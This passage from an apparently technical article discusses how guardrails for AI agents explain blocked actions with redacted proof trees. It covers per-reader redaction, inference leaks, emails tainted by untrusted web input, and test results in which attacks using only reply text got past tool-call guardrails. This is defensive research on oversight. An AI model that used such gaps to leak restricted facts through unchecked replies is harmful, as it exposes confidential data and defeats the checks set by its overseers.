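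Palumbo and colleagues avoid this by sending the correction back to the private side. The model that rewrites the reply receives only its rejected draft and a description of the violation, not the conversations behind the draft, so it can remove details but can't look up new ones. The manager's agent receives only a reply that has passed the policy. The rejected draft still contains the appointments, and the rewrite may repeat them, so the guardrail has to check the second attempt too. FORGE does this with the same fallible classifier.

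### Redacting a proof tree

Access-control researchers faced this conflict long before language-model agents existed. In 2004, Apu Kapadia, Geetanjali Sampemane and Roy Campbell described Know, a system that gives users feedback about refused requests while protecting the access policy. A second policy, called a meta-policy, limits what the feedback may disclose, and Know uses cost functions to choose helpful feedback within those limits.

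The minimum-cost semiring allows something similar, because a guardrail can give an infinite cost to any fact that a particular reader may not see. For the blocked email, a reader who isn't allowed to know about the web page gets a complete nine-minute proof through the vendor document instead of the six-minute proof through the web page.

If the secret file is off limits, both proofs cost ∞ and the guardrail has to cut something. Hiding only the file's name isn't enough, because the rest of the branch shows that a secret file exists. Cutting the whole branch leaves this:

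```
Deny(e5)
├─ ExternalSend(e5)
├─ Tainted(e5)
│  ├─ DependsOn(e5, e2)
│  └─ Tainted(e2)
│     └─ UntrustedInput(e2)
└─ [withheld]
```

A reader who knows R5 can infer `HasSecret(e5)`, since it is the only missing premise. R5 is also the policy's only denial rule, so someone who knows the policy learns from the block alone that a secret reached the email, whatever the message contains.

A redacted message hides a fact from a reader only if, given everything else the reader knows, the guardrail could have sent the same message had that fact been false. Suppose outside emails also need a supervisor's approval, and the guardrail sends "This email needs a review" when either rule is violated. A user who doesn't know whether the email was approved can't tell which rule fired, but a user who knows it was approved can tell that it was the other rule.

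Different readers would then get different versions of the same proof:

| Reader | What the reader may know | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The whole record | The full proof tree and the saved facts |
| Developer without access to the documents | The rules and event types | The tree with labels in place of names and text |
| User without access to the secret file | The request, the vendor document and the web page | A general refusal, permitted advice and a way to ask for review |
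| Agent | The events in its context | References to those events and a permitted next step |

The agent has already read the secret file, so a reference to e4 gives it nothing new, but an explanation that draws on company records can reveal new facts. In Wu and Gong's onboarding-folder case, the guardrail has a record that a "Team Reference Sheet" is really a restricted document about headcount planning. If it includes this in its explanation, the agent may repeat it to the user. Many guardrails check only tool calls and would not stop that reply. In the LeanGuard tests, attacks that needed only response text still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer-service and travel runs. Unless the guardrail also checks replies, it should send the agent only what the user is allowed to know.

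Redaction removes some useful advice, though sometimes less than one might expect. Two removal sets would let a new run send the email, {e4} and {e2, e3}. A user who isn't allowed to know about the secret file can still be advised to leave out both the vendor document and the web page, which is the second set. But if the web page is confidential too, neither set can be shown in full, and leaving out only the vendor document wouldn't lift the block. A guardrail should offer a removal set only when the reader is allowed to see every event in it.

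The user also can no longer check the result. A proof checker would reject the tree above because a premise of R5 is missing, so the user has to trust that the withheld branch supports the block. If the guardrail keeps the complete tree, an auditor with the right clearance can check it and confirm the block to the user without disclosing the file.
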